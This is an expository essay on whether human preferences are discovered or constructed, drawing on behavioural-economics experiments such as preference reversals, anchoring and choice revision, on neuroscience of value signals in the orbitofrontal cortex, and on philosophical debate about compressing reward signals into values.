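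Stable choices alone can't show whether people discover or construct their preferences. Suppose the Saturday worker has never done a coin-toss job. In one version of her life, the first employer to mention such work suggests an average pay of $60, and in another he suggests $160. In either version, after a year she knows the lowest average pay she will accept and gives the same figure every week. If the figure doesn't differ between the two versions, experience probably uncovered a preference she already had. If it is higher in the second, the first employer helped create her preference and experience made it permanent.

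Researchers can't see what one person would prefer after starting from each of two different points, but they can randomly assign people to different starting points and check whether the groups end up with the same preferences.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known conflict between elicitation methods is the preference reversal, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported in 1971. People choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they rejected. Grether and Plott, two economists who suspected a flaw in the psychologists' methods, repeated the work under stricter conditions in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979).

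In one of their pairs, the safer bet had 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one of losing $1, while the riskier bet had 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 of losing $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. The students chose between the bets in six such pairs and also gave the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. To encourage honest prices, the experimenters drew a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, she sold the bet for that amount, and otherwise she played it. Asking for more than the bet was worth to her could only make her miss offers she would have liked. Collins and James (2015) note that most work on reversals compares direct choice with this selling procedure.

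One group received a flat fee, and the other played out one of their decisions for money.

| | Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 71 of 127 choices (56%) | 14 of 132 (11%) |
| Real money | 69 of 99 choices (70%) | 22 of 174 (13%) |

Real money didn't remove the usual reversal, which counts against the view that carelessness caused it. As a share of all choices, the reversal barely changed, from 27% to 25%. Economists often cite a rise from 56% to 70% as evidence that incentives made reversals worse, but those figures are shares of the times students chose the safer bet, and students playing for money chose it less often.

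In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) attribute the pattern to the form of the answer. Because a price is a sum of money, people give more weight to the payoffs when they set a price than when they choose. The $16 then counts for more, so people set a high price on the riskier bet. The paper also reports a similar reversal between payments at different times.

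This explains how the two answers can differ, but not whether either is right. Someone who thinks people discover their preferences can say that choosing reveals what the student wants and pricing distorts it. Someone who thinks people construct them can say that she weighs chances against money differently in each task and has no underlying weights that exist independently of the tasks.

### Whether practice in a market removes reversals

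Plott's hypothesis predicts that reversals will fade with practice. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) varied incentives, repetition and feedback, in markets and outside them. Collins and James credit Grether and Cox with reducing the number of reversals. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals went in both directions about equally often, as they might if people had settled preferences and made random errors.

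Other anomalies lasted longer. From the late 1990s, Sugden, Robin Cubitt, Graham Loomes and Chris Starmer tested Plott's hypothesis and found that violations of expected utility often persisted after people had repeated the tasks for real money, sometimes in a market. That counts against the claim that experience turns everyone into an expected-utility maximiser. It is weaker evidence against stable preferences, because stable preferences can violate expected utility, as those of many of the Canadian students who divided money between two accounts seemed to.

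A market can also remove an anomaly by giving people a price to copy. In one of these experiments, published in 2003, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found that bidders in repeated auctions tended to move their bids towards the last market price. Copying makes sense when other bidders know something about the object, such as whether a painting is genuine. But they don't know how much a woman dislikes risk, so if her bids for a gamble converge on theirs, she may have learned the market price without discovering what the gamble is worth to her.

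### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, used starting points that plainly gave no useful information. In one experiment, 55 business students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each of six products at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest digits offered $16. Yet more than 95% of all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball.

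So the students seem to have had a definite ranking of the products but no definite rate for exchanging them for money. In a preference model, their digits would affect only one parameter, the taste for money, and not the products' relative values. Ariely and colleagues also report that experience of a product didn't weaken the effect and that market forces don't necessarily reduce it. They conclude that a demand curve, which shows how much people buy at each price, need not reflect what consumers truly prefer.

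Later teams found weaker effects. In another of the original experiments, students said how much someone would have to pay them to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents wanted about 40. When Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated this experiment in 2014, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. In 2012, Maniadis, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had found that arbitrary numbers had little or no effect in experiments with ordinary goods and lotteries.

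Maniadis, Tufano and List also explained why one striking result deserves less confidence than it usually gets. If π is the probability that an effect is real before anyone tests for it, w is the probability that a study detects a real effect, and α is the probability that it reports one that isn't there, then after one positive study the probability that the effect is real is

πw / (πw + α(1 − π)).

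With π at 10%, w at 80% and α at 5%, the probability is 64%. A second study of the same quality would raise it to 97% if positive and lower it to 27% if negative. The 10% is only an illustration, and someone who had seen anchoring in many other settings would start higher.

If the weaker results are right, an irrelevant number may still shift a price slightly, but most of the price comes from something else, which could be a preference the person already had. This wouldn't save the whole hypothesis, because reversals between choosing and pricing don't depend on arbitrary numbers.

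### How an arbitrary start can pass a consistency test

Suppose a student with $100 values a keyboard at $20 after seeing a low starting number, but would have valued it at $60 after seeing a high one. Here is one choice from each case.

| Starting number | Price of keyboard | She prefers | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $30 | $100 and no keyboard | $70 and a keyboard |
| High | $50 | $50 and a keyboard | $100 and no keyboard |

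Together, these choices imply that she prefers a keyboard and $50 to a keyboard and $70, and no utility function that values money can fit that preference. But a real student sees only one starting number. After the low number, she could refuse the keyboard at every price above $20 and accept it at every price below, and a simple utility function would fit all her choices. One could also fit her choices after the high number. She would get a perfect score on the ranking test either way, because the test compares her choices only with one another.

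MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes the process as imprinting, in which preferences are malleable at first and become largely fixed after a person's initial decision. If so, a model fitted to someone's later choices may predict the next ones very well, so a good parameter set exists. But nobody could have found those parameters before the first decision, however much they knew about the person's tastes, without also knowing what number the person would see.

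In some cases, even whether a value is positive or negative may be unsettled. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argue in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. In one study, they asked some students how much they would pay to hear a poetry reading and others how much they would want to be paid to hear it. Students in the first group offered more for longer readings and those in the second demanded more, so each group's answers were orderly even though one group treated the reading as a benefit and the other as a burden.

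### Let people correct their own choices

In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote that people normally correct inconsistent preferences once they notice them. Sugden points out that they offered no evidence for this. Later researchers have tested the claim by showing people their own inconsistencies.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 people, mostly students, which principles they wanted their choices to follow. If a question about a principle came up for payment, anyone who had selected that principle had a choice made for them according to it. On average, about 85% of participants selected each principle. Participants then chose among gambles that tend to produce violations of the principles, and those who had selected a principle broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, participants saw each conflict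 between their choices and a principle they had selected. They could change the choices, drop the principle, do both or leave the conflict alone.

| Principle | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped principle | Left conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same question returns | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore the removal of an option you didn't choose | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
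| If you prefer A to B and B to C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a part that two gambles share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Keep your preference when both gambles are mixed with a third | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the gamble with better chances at every level of prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

So people changed their choices more than three times as often as they dropped the principle. The 47% depends on the mix of questions, because the principle about better chances produced 194 of the 468 violations. If each principle counts equally, the figure is 57%. People left more conflicts alone towards the end, so tiredness may explain some of those cases.

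In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments. Many students chose differently when the same investment was presented as two stages of chance rather than one. Benjamin and colleagues showed them both answers and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session a few weeks later, inconsistent answers fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%, and circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

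They also fitted a standard formula for risk aversion to the students' choices before and after reconsidering. The part of the choices that the formula treated as random error shrank by 70%, while average risk aversion showed no systematic change. That is roughly what we would expect if the first answers were noisy versions of real preferences. But the students violated one principle as often after reconsidering as before, the principle that people should ignore outcomes that could have happened but didn't.

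### Whether people would follow any rule

People might revise their choices because they think the experimenter wants them to. To check for this, Benjamin and colleagues also let students revise pairs of choices that were already consistent, which made up about half of the pairs. Students revised 1.9% of the consistent pairs and 46.0% of the inconsistent ones, so they weren't changing answers at random. They may still have felt pressure to revise the inconsistent pairs, because only those look like mistakes that someone is pointing out.

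As a tougher check, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each principle, such as a rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Only about 10% of participants selected these opposite rules. When those participants made choices that broke one, they changed the choices 20% of the time and dropped the rule 35% of the time, so most people weren't willing to follow just any rule.

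The check gave a different result in an online study of 500 people, which tested only the principle about mixing two gambles with a third. People who had selected that principle changed their choices to fit it in 31% of violations, and people who had selected its opposite also changed theirs in 31%. These revisions therefore aren't evidence that people had been committed to the principle all along.

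Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026, *Reconsidering mistakes*) reanalysed the laboratory data one principle at a time. People revised towards a principle reliably more often than towards its opposite for only two of the six principles, the removal of an unchosen option and the rule about A, B and C. The researchers repeated the first test online with 451 people and confirmed the result, though the effects were smaller. Their negative findings for the other four principles are less informative. For example, people violated the rule opposite to choosing the same way twice only seven times, so that comparison could hardly have detected a difference.

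Another objection, from Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, is that the silly opposites make the ordinary principles look better than they are, and that abstract diagrams hide any reason to break them. They showed 237 people gambles like these, in which one random draw decides both payoffs.

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
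|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 62% chance of at least €9 and the second only 58%. The first is therefore the right choice under the principle about better chances. Someone who hates regret might still take the second, because if the last column comes up, the first pays nothing and the second pays €30.

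Among violations with a clear interpretation, about 70% were intentional, meaning that the person ended up rejecting the principle and still breaking it. The other 30% were mistakes, meaning that the person ended up accepting the principle and following it. Nielsen and Rehbeck found nearly the reverse.

Much of the gap probably comes from who gets counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had selected a principle in advance. Herweg and colleagues also included people who never selected the principle, and if one of them broke it and then changed nothing, they counted that as an intentional violation. Their published percentages work out to about 167 intentional violations, and about 143 cases in which someone had broken the principle without having selected it. So up to 143 of the 167 could come from people who changed nothing, either because they meant their choices or because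 they didn't want to bother. At least 24 came from people who first selected a principle and then gave it up.

### Whether reflection reveals a preference or creates one

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat a revised choice as a better guide to what someone wants, because they make it with more information. Benjamin and colleagues assume that revised choices are closer to what a person would choose after full deliberation and without reasoning errors. Both assumptions are normative, though many people would accept them.

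But a person may also use a principle to settle a question on which she had no view. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and reported switching them all to match the rule. The participant may have used the rule as a tie-breaker and been equally happy to switch the other way. The revised choices would agree with the rule whether the participant had corrected a mistake or had no preference to begin with.

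One way to find out is to have people consider the same cases in different orders and see whether they end up with the same answer. Kahneman described an informal example in a 2015 email to Sugden. People imagine arriving at a theatre to find that they have lost their ticket, or cash equal to its price, and say whether they would buy a ticket. When people considered the lost ticket first, they often said they wouldn't buy another, then changed their minds after considering the lost cash. When they considered the cash first, they said they would buy a ticket and kept to that answer for the lost ticket. Both orders tended to end in buying, as they should if people already thought that one way of looking at the loss was better.

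In Kahneman's other example, people choose between two medical programmes, and their choice reverses depending on whether the programmes are described by how many people they would save or how many would die. When he showed people both of their answers, they were "dumbfounded" and had no strong sense that either was closer to their real preference. He concluded that in such cases people have no underlying preference to discover.

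The revision experiments have not tested this as directly. Nielsen and Rehbeck's results differ from those of Herweg and colleagues, which suggests that the outcome depends on how people reflect, but the two teams also used different people and mostly different gambles. Studies by Humphrey and Kruse in 2024 and 2025, which Herweg and colleagues summarise, gave participants arguments against their choices, but participants often kept those choices. A cleaner test would give everyone the same gambles, randomly vary which principle or argument they saw first, and check whether their final choices differed. Asking them again a month later wouldn't be enough, since a newly created preference can last as long as an old one.

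### When a person has no ranking

A person who can't rank two options has incomplete preferences. Ordinary experiments hide this because they require her to choose one. If the Saturday worker has to choose between a sure job and a day with her sister, she will pick one even if she can't rank them, and the employer's software will record that she prefers it.

She might also be indifferent, which is different from having no ranking. Someone who is indifferent between two options should prefer either one as soon as it gets slightly better. If the worker can't decide between her sister and a job at $80, and still can't decide when the pay rises to $81, she wasn't indifferent at $80. She either has no ranking or can't notice a difference of a dollar. The second explanation is less likely if she still can't decide after a rise of $10.

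She may also have a complete but complicated ranking. Suppose she doesn't know the odds of two bets and spreads her money between them. She may be unable to compare them, or she may definitely dislike unknown odds and be spreading the risk. In *Difficult Decisions*, Yoram Halevy, David Walker-Jones and Lanny Zrill try to tell these explanations apart with a paid procedure. If a person has complete preferences of any of several very general kinds, her choices in the procedure should fall within certain limits. Choices outside those limits therefore suggest that she can't rank the options.

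In their experiment, choices that didn't fit expected utility usually didn't fit the general theories of complete preferences either. People whose choices suggested that they couldn't rank some options were also more likely to randomise on purpose. This supports the view that preference models sometimes fail because people's preferences have gaps, not because the models use the wrong formula. But choices could also violate all the theories tested if people made mistakes or had complete preferences that none of those theories allow. And people who can't rank some bets with unknown odds could still have firm preferences about nearly everything else.

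### The rational agent inside the person

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden argued in 2016 that much of behavioural economics takes for granted that people have true preferences to discover. Economists who want to help people choose better often try to remove the effects of error from people's choices and treat what remains as their true preferences. The critics say this approach treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants, and that nobody has shown that the agent exists.

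Their example is a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the display. Even with no limits on his attention, knowledge, reasoning or self-control, he might still want cake more when he sees it first, because logic doesn't require his desire for cake to be the same wherever it is displayed. If so, the cafeteria can't work out where to put the cake by correcting for his errors.

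Kahneman disagreed when Sugden sent him the paper. He thought people often have preferences about the conditions in which they choose. Many would say they are more truly themselves when they are calm and have had time to think, and someone who eats too many sweets may feel that his true self eats fewer. In his view, this true self needn't be consistent, and on some questions it has no answer. Sugden replied that wherever Kahneman relied on a true self, he was still assuming a steady preference behind the unsteady choices. They agreed that they still differed mainly on how often people have such steady judgments, and Sugden expected to find fewer of them than Kahneman did.

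In a different reply, as Benjamin and colleagues summarise it, the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman argues that economists can usefully attribute a hidden, steady preference to someone without supposing that it exists. The attributed preference is an account of what matters most to an ordinary person, who can "affirm or dispute" it. This view doesn't require an inner agent, and it suits an adviser who can ask the customer whether he would rather have the fruit in front.

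It is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether the account is true. Hausman points out that such preferences are a problem if nobody can learn about them from what people do, and Benjamin and colleagues offer their revision procedure as one way to learn about them. But if the customer agrees with whichever account he hears first, that he loves cake or that he wants to be healthy, his agreement gives the cafeteria no reason to prefer either account.

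## Look for evidence of valuation in the brain

Someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can behave exactly like someone with weak preferences who chooses carefully, but their brains might differ. If some group of neurons carried a score for each option before the choice, a neuroscientist could measure whose scores were further apart. This comparison would assume that a given firing rate means the same thing in both brains, but the neuroscientist could avoid that assumption by comparing one person's scores in two situations.

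### Cells that track the value of juice

The best-known evidence for such scores comes from Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (2006). They offered thirsty monkeys two juices in varying amounts and recorded single cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. They used the monkeys' choices to calculate an exchange rate between the juices. For example, if a monkey offered one unit of grape juice or three of apple takes each about half the time, grape is worth three times as much per unit to the monkey (Harvard Gazette, *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics*, 2007).

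The recordings revealed three kinds of cell. The activity of offer value cells followed the value of one of the juices on offer. Chosen value cells followed the value of whatever the monkey took, so they should respond about equally to one unit of grape and three of apple. The activity of a third kind depended on which juice the monkey chose, regardless of the amount. The responses of all three kinds were the same whether a juice appeared on the left or the right. The chosen value cells are the most striking, because neither the type of juice nor its volume is enough to predict their activity.

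The signals also shift when preferences do. In experiments described in Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, as animals kept drinking a combination of blackcurrant and grape juice, they gave up less and less blackcurrant for the same amount of grape, and the cells' responses shifted to match. In people, brain imaging suggests that one region responds to the value of money, smells, tastes and faces, and that part of it tracks the rate at which a person trades money for seeing an attractive face. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a 2023 review, summarises this evidence but questions whether people have a common currency of value.

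Researchers have to interfere with the cells to find out whether they affect choices. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) reports that a low electric current in the region raised the value of individual offers and biased monkeys' choices. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that weak stimulation could also disrupt the comparison of offers without changing their values. These results are good evidence that the region helps to produce choices. They are weaker evidence that it does so by computing values, because the experimenters had to infer the values from the monkeys' choices.

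### The case against values in the brain

Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the recordings have other explanations. They use "value" to mean a single number for each option, on a scale that covers every kind of good and doesn't depend on what else is available. They accept that brains may compute such numbers when necessary, but doubt that brains usually choose this way.

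In an early study from 1999, cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. That looks like the result of a comparison, whereas a value should be an input to it. Some later studies found responses that varied less with the alternative, but Hayden and Niv say most findings depend on the alternatives. They also point out that some cells in the region fire more for better options, others fire less, and most show no relation to value. Cells that only signal which option is present could produce the same mixture, because most experiments use only a few options and some cells would respond most to the best one by chance.

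A signal can correlate with value even when nothing has computed that value. When a swarm of bees needs a new home, the possible sites differ in about 20 ways that matter. Each scout assesses three or four of these features, inaccurately, and advertises the site if it seems good enough. The advertising correlates weakly with the quality of the sites, and the swarm chooses the site that first attracts enough followers.

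Hayden and Niv suggest two ways a brain could choose without values. One is to compare the options on a single feature and go on to the next feature only if the first doesn't decide the matter. The other is to learn directly which actions to take, as in the actor–critic method from machine learning. The critic predicts how much reward a situation will bring, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that bring more than predicted and less likely to repeat those that bring less.

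| Action | Drops of juice | Actor's tendency during learning | Tendency at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Third | 3 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The trained actor gets as much juice as possible, but nobody could tell from its tendencies that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

People sometimes behave as if they had learned in this way. In a 2015 experiment that Hayden and Niv cite, participants learned which of two options won more often, and which of two others lost less often. When they then chose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair, they tended to take the one that could only lose. They had earlier learned to avoid the first and pick the second. But a brain that scored each option relative to its usual alternative would make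 the same mistake, so the result is stronger evidence against values on a fixed scale than against valuation in general.

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If cells encode value, their response to a new combination of two offers of 0.1 ml of juice should resemble their response to a single offer of 0.2 ml. Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had run this test. Cells that encoded the volume of juice rather than its value would also pass, so it would be better to combine different juices, as long as the monkey didn't mind having both.

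Hayden and Niv would also like to see the response stay the same when researchers change a preference without changing the item's worth, for example by showing the item repeatedly. Activity in the region does change in such cases, which suggests to them that it follows preference. But someone who defines worth by preference would say that the item's worth had changed. Hayden and Niv call this the neuroeconomic relativity problem. To tell value cells from preference cells, we would need cases where value and preference differ, but we have no measure of value that is independent of preference.

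### Whether recordings can reveal a mistake

Shi, Ballesta and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, think that neuronal recordings can provide the independent measure. Two monkeys chose between juices in 241 sessions, with the offers shown sometimes together and sometimes one after the other. When the offers came in turn, the monkeys favoured the second. Suppose a monkey treats a unit of grape juice as worth 3.2 units of apple when grape comes second and 2.8 when it comes first. It would make the same choices whether it valued any juice more when it came second, or valued each juice the same in either order but compared them in a biased way.

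The offer value cells showed no effect of order, and the bias appeared only during comparison. Shi and colleagues conclude that the monkeys were failing to get what they valued most.

The monkeys also chose less consistently when the offers came one after the other. This could mean that the scores were closer together or that the comparison was noisier, the same ambiguity as with the two women, but within a single animal. The activity of the offer value cells covered a narrower range in these trials, which suggests closer scores, though the difference was borderline (p = 0.06 on one test and 0.02 on another). But the monkeys may still have cared about the juice just as much and registered the offers less clearly.

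This kind of evidence could decide between the two views, but the argument about order depends on choices more than it seems to. Researchers identify offer value cells by matching their activity to values inferred from choices. Shi and colleagues then trust the cells over the choices where the two disagree. That is reasonable if the cells represent the monkey's values and later stages only distort them. But if the monkey's preference isn't complete until the monkey has compared the offers, the cells show an early step in forming that preference, and the bias is part of it.

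Experiments that damage or switch off the orbitofrontal cortex have given mixed results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that switching off the medial part in rats left their economic choices unchanged. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need the region for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that several other regions carry value signals and that interfering with them also affects decisions. So failing to find values in one place doesn't show that the brain has none. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) still builds its model from the three kinds of cell and describes their responses as the same whatever the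 alternatives, a claim Hayden and Niv dispute.

### Values as a pattern in reward signals

Even the actor–critic method needs a reward signal and has to put different kinds of reward on one scale to add them up. Hayden and Niv grant this but say the rewards needn't be consistent in the way economic values must be. John Wentworth and David Lorell make that consistency the test of whether a person has values.

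In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell imagine a computer-generated video of a strange object, a "squirgle". There is no squirgle outside the video, but viewers can predict that a shiny spot will still be there later and discover a scratch they had missed. They say the squirgle is a thing to the extent that the images can be described more compactly as views of one object. In the same way, a person's values are a thing to the extent that the reward signals in her brain can be described compactly as coming from one consistent valuation.

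Suppose we recorded the Saturday worker's reward signals for 1,000 experiences as a list of 1,000 numbers. By this test, she would have values if scores for 20 kinds of experience reproduced nearly all of the numbers, but not if their shortest description were almost as long as the list. Wentworth and Lorell stress that the claim that people would pass this test is empirical and could turn out false, in which case "the skeptic would be entirely correct". They describe what would count as evidence but offer no measurements.

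The test also separates a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. The squirgle changes if a different one appears on the screen, but if a viewer notices a feathery patch that was there all along, only her beliefs about it change. Wentworth and Lorell give ageing and pregnancy as examples of times when values change, as the body starts to produce different rewards. Only beliefs change when, for example, someone who thinks he values power finds that he is more squeamish than he expected about stepping on others to get it. If he would have felt the same at any earlier time, he was wrong about his values, and they haven't changed.

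A commenter described rats that dislike salt until their bodies run short of it, and then find it rewarding. The commenter thought it more insightful to say that the rats always valued a stable body chemistry. A defender of the essay replied that the shorter description is the right one, so the rats' values stayed the same if one valuation describes both periods more compactly than two.

The same rule limits when we can treat an offer made by phone as a different outcome to keep the Saturday worker consistent. The compression test allows that distinction only if it shortens the description of many signals. But several descriptions may tie for shortest, and which ones are shortest depends on the language used to write them.

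Another commenter imagined losing all reward signals and receiving a controller to program new ones. He thought he would use his values to choose the rewards, so his values couldn't just be whatever the rewards showed. The defender compared this to a messaging company that loses its database and restores it from a temporary copy, even though the database is usually the source of truth. The comparison seems right about ordinary life, but it means a person's values at a given moment can depend on rewards that stopped long ago.

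### Wants that people disown

Wentworth and Lorell treat the rush from a drug as an unreliable signal. If half of a television screen suddenly turns blue, we conclude that the television has broken, not that half of the squirgle it was showing has become a blue square. Similarly, drugs are well known to disturb rewards, so a rush is more likely to be interference than evidence of what someone values.

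Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motivation, disagreed. Some people say that a drug hacks their reward system, while others say that they like it and it's awesome. Byrnes thinks the difference lies in how people feel about the idea of themselves pursuing the drug. If the idea appeals to them, they see the desire as their own and plan to satisfy it. If it repels them, perhaps for social reasons, they experience the urge as an intrusion. On this view, people who call the reward signal unreliable are expressing another motive rather than detecting a fault in the signal.

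Byrnes also describes someone whose allergy pill makes him more and more tired. At first he resents the tiredness as an obstacle to his work. Eventually he gives up on the work and just wants to sleep. The pill affects him throughout, but by the end he no longer sees the tiredness as interference.

The defender replied that the essay could account for this. A person's model of the world includes himself, so the drug and the idea of himself pursuing it can produce different rewards, and he can estimate a separate value for each. Bob, the smoker, might assign a positive value to cigarettes and a negative one to being a smoker, but a compact summary of both values doesn't tell us which to act on.

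Compression may not even settle the first entry. Suppose each cigarette adds 5 to Bob's reward signal. We can write that cigarettes are worth 5 to him, or that they are worth nothing and nicotine adds a false 5. The two descriptions are about equally long and reproduce the same signals. We can find a fault in a television by comparing its parts with the design. Biologists can show how nicotine acts on the brain, but everything else Bob enjoys also acts on his brain, and we can't tell from the chemistry which of these effects count as faults.

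### From a signal to what a person values

The best experimental result for believers in neural values would be a group of cells that passes the additivity test with mixed juices, responds to each option in the same way whatever the alternatives, and changes choices when researchers stimulate it. This would be strong evidence that something in the brain corresponds to the numbers in a preference model. If two sets of parameters predict choices equally well, it could also show which one better describes how the brain produces those choices.

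We would still need a normative assumption to treat the quantity as what the person values, just as we did when we had only the person's choices. The Saturday worker takes the coin toss when her friend phones and regrets it every time. If the quantity in her brain cells is higher for the coin toss during the call, that explains why she takes it, but it doesn't show that her regret is mistaken.

Steiner expects that even the exact state of a brain can be interpreted in different ways. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, he challenges people who are looking for true values to state how their favourite procedure models humans, explain why that way of modelling them is good, and compare it with reasonable alternatives. The ideas about the brain already give different answers when applied to Bob.

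| Procedure | Probable conclusion about Bob |
|---|---|
| Read the cells that score options before he chooses | He wants to smoke |
| Find the shortest description of his reward signals | He values smoking, or nicotine distorts the signals |
| Check which wants he owns | It depends how he feels about being a smoker |

All three procedures could use the same perfect scan, so a better scanner wouldn't help us choose between them. This supports Steiner's view of Bob's smoking, unless some shared assumption about people favours one procedure. It doesn't show that the procedures would give conflicting answers about much else.

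The discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's essay also shows why some leftover uncertainty needn't matter. Physicists can treat the temperature of a gas as a hidden number that determines how widely the speeds of its particles vary. Even someone who knew the velocity of every particle could only estimate that number, but the error would be too small to matter for practical purposes such as heating a house. The room for disagreement about Bob is much larger, and it affects what an assistant should do for him.
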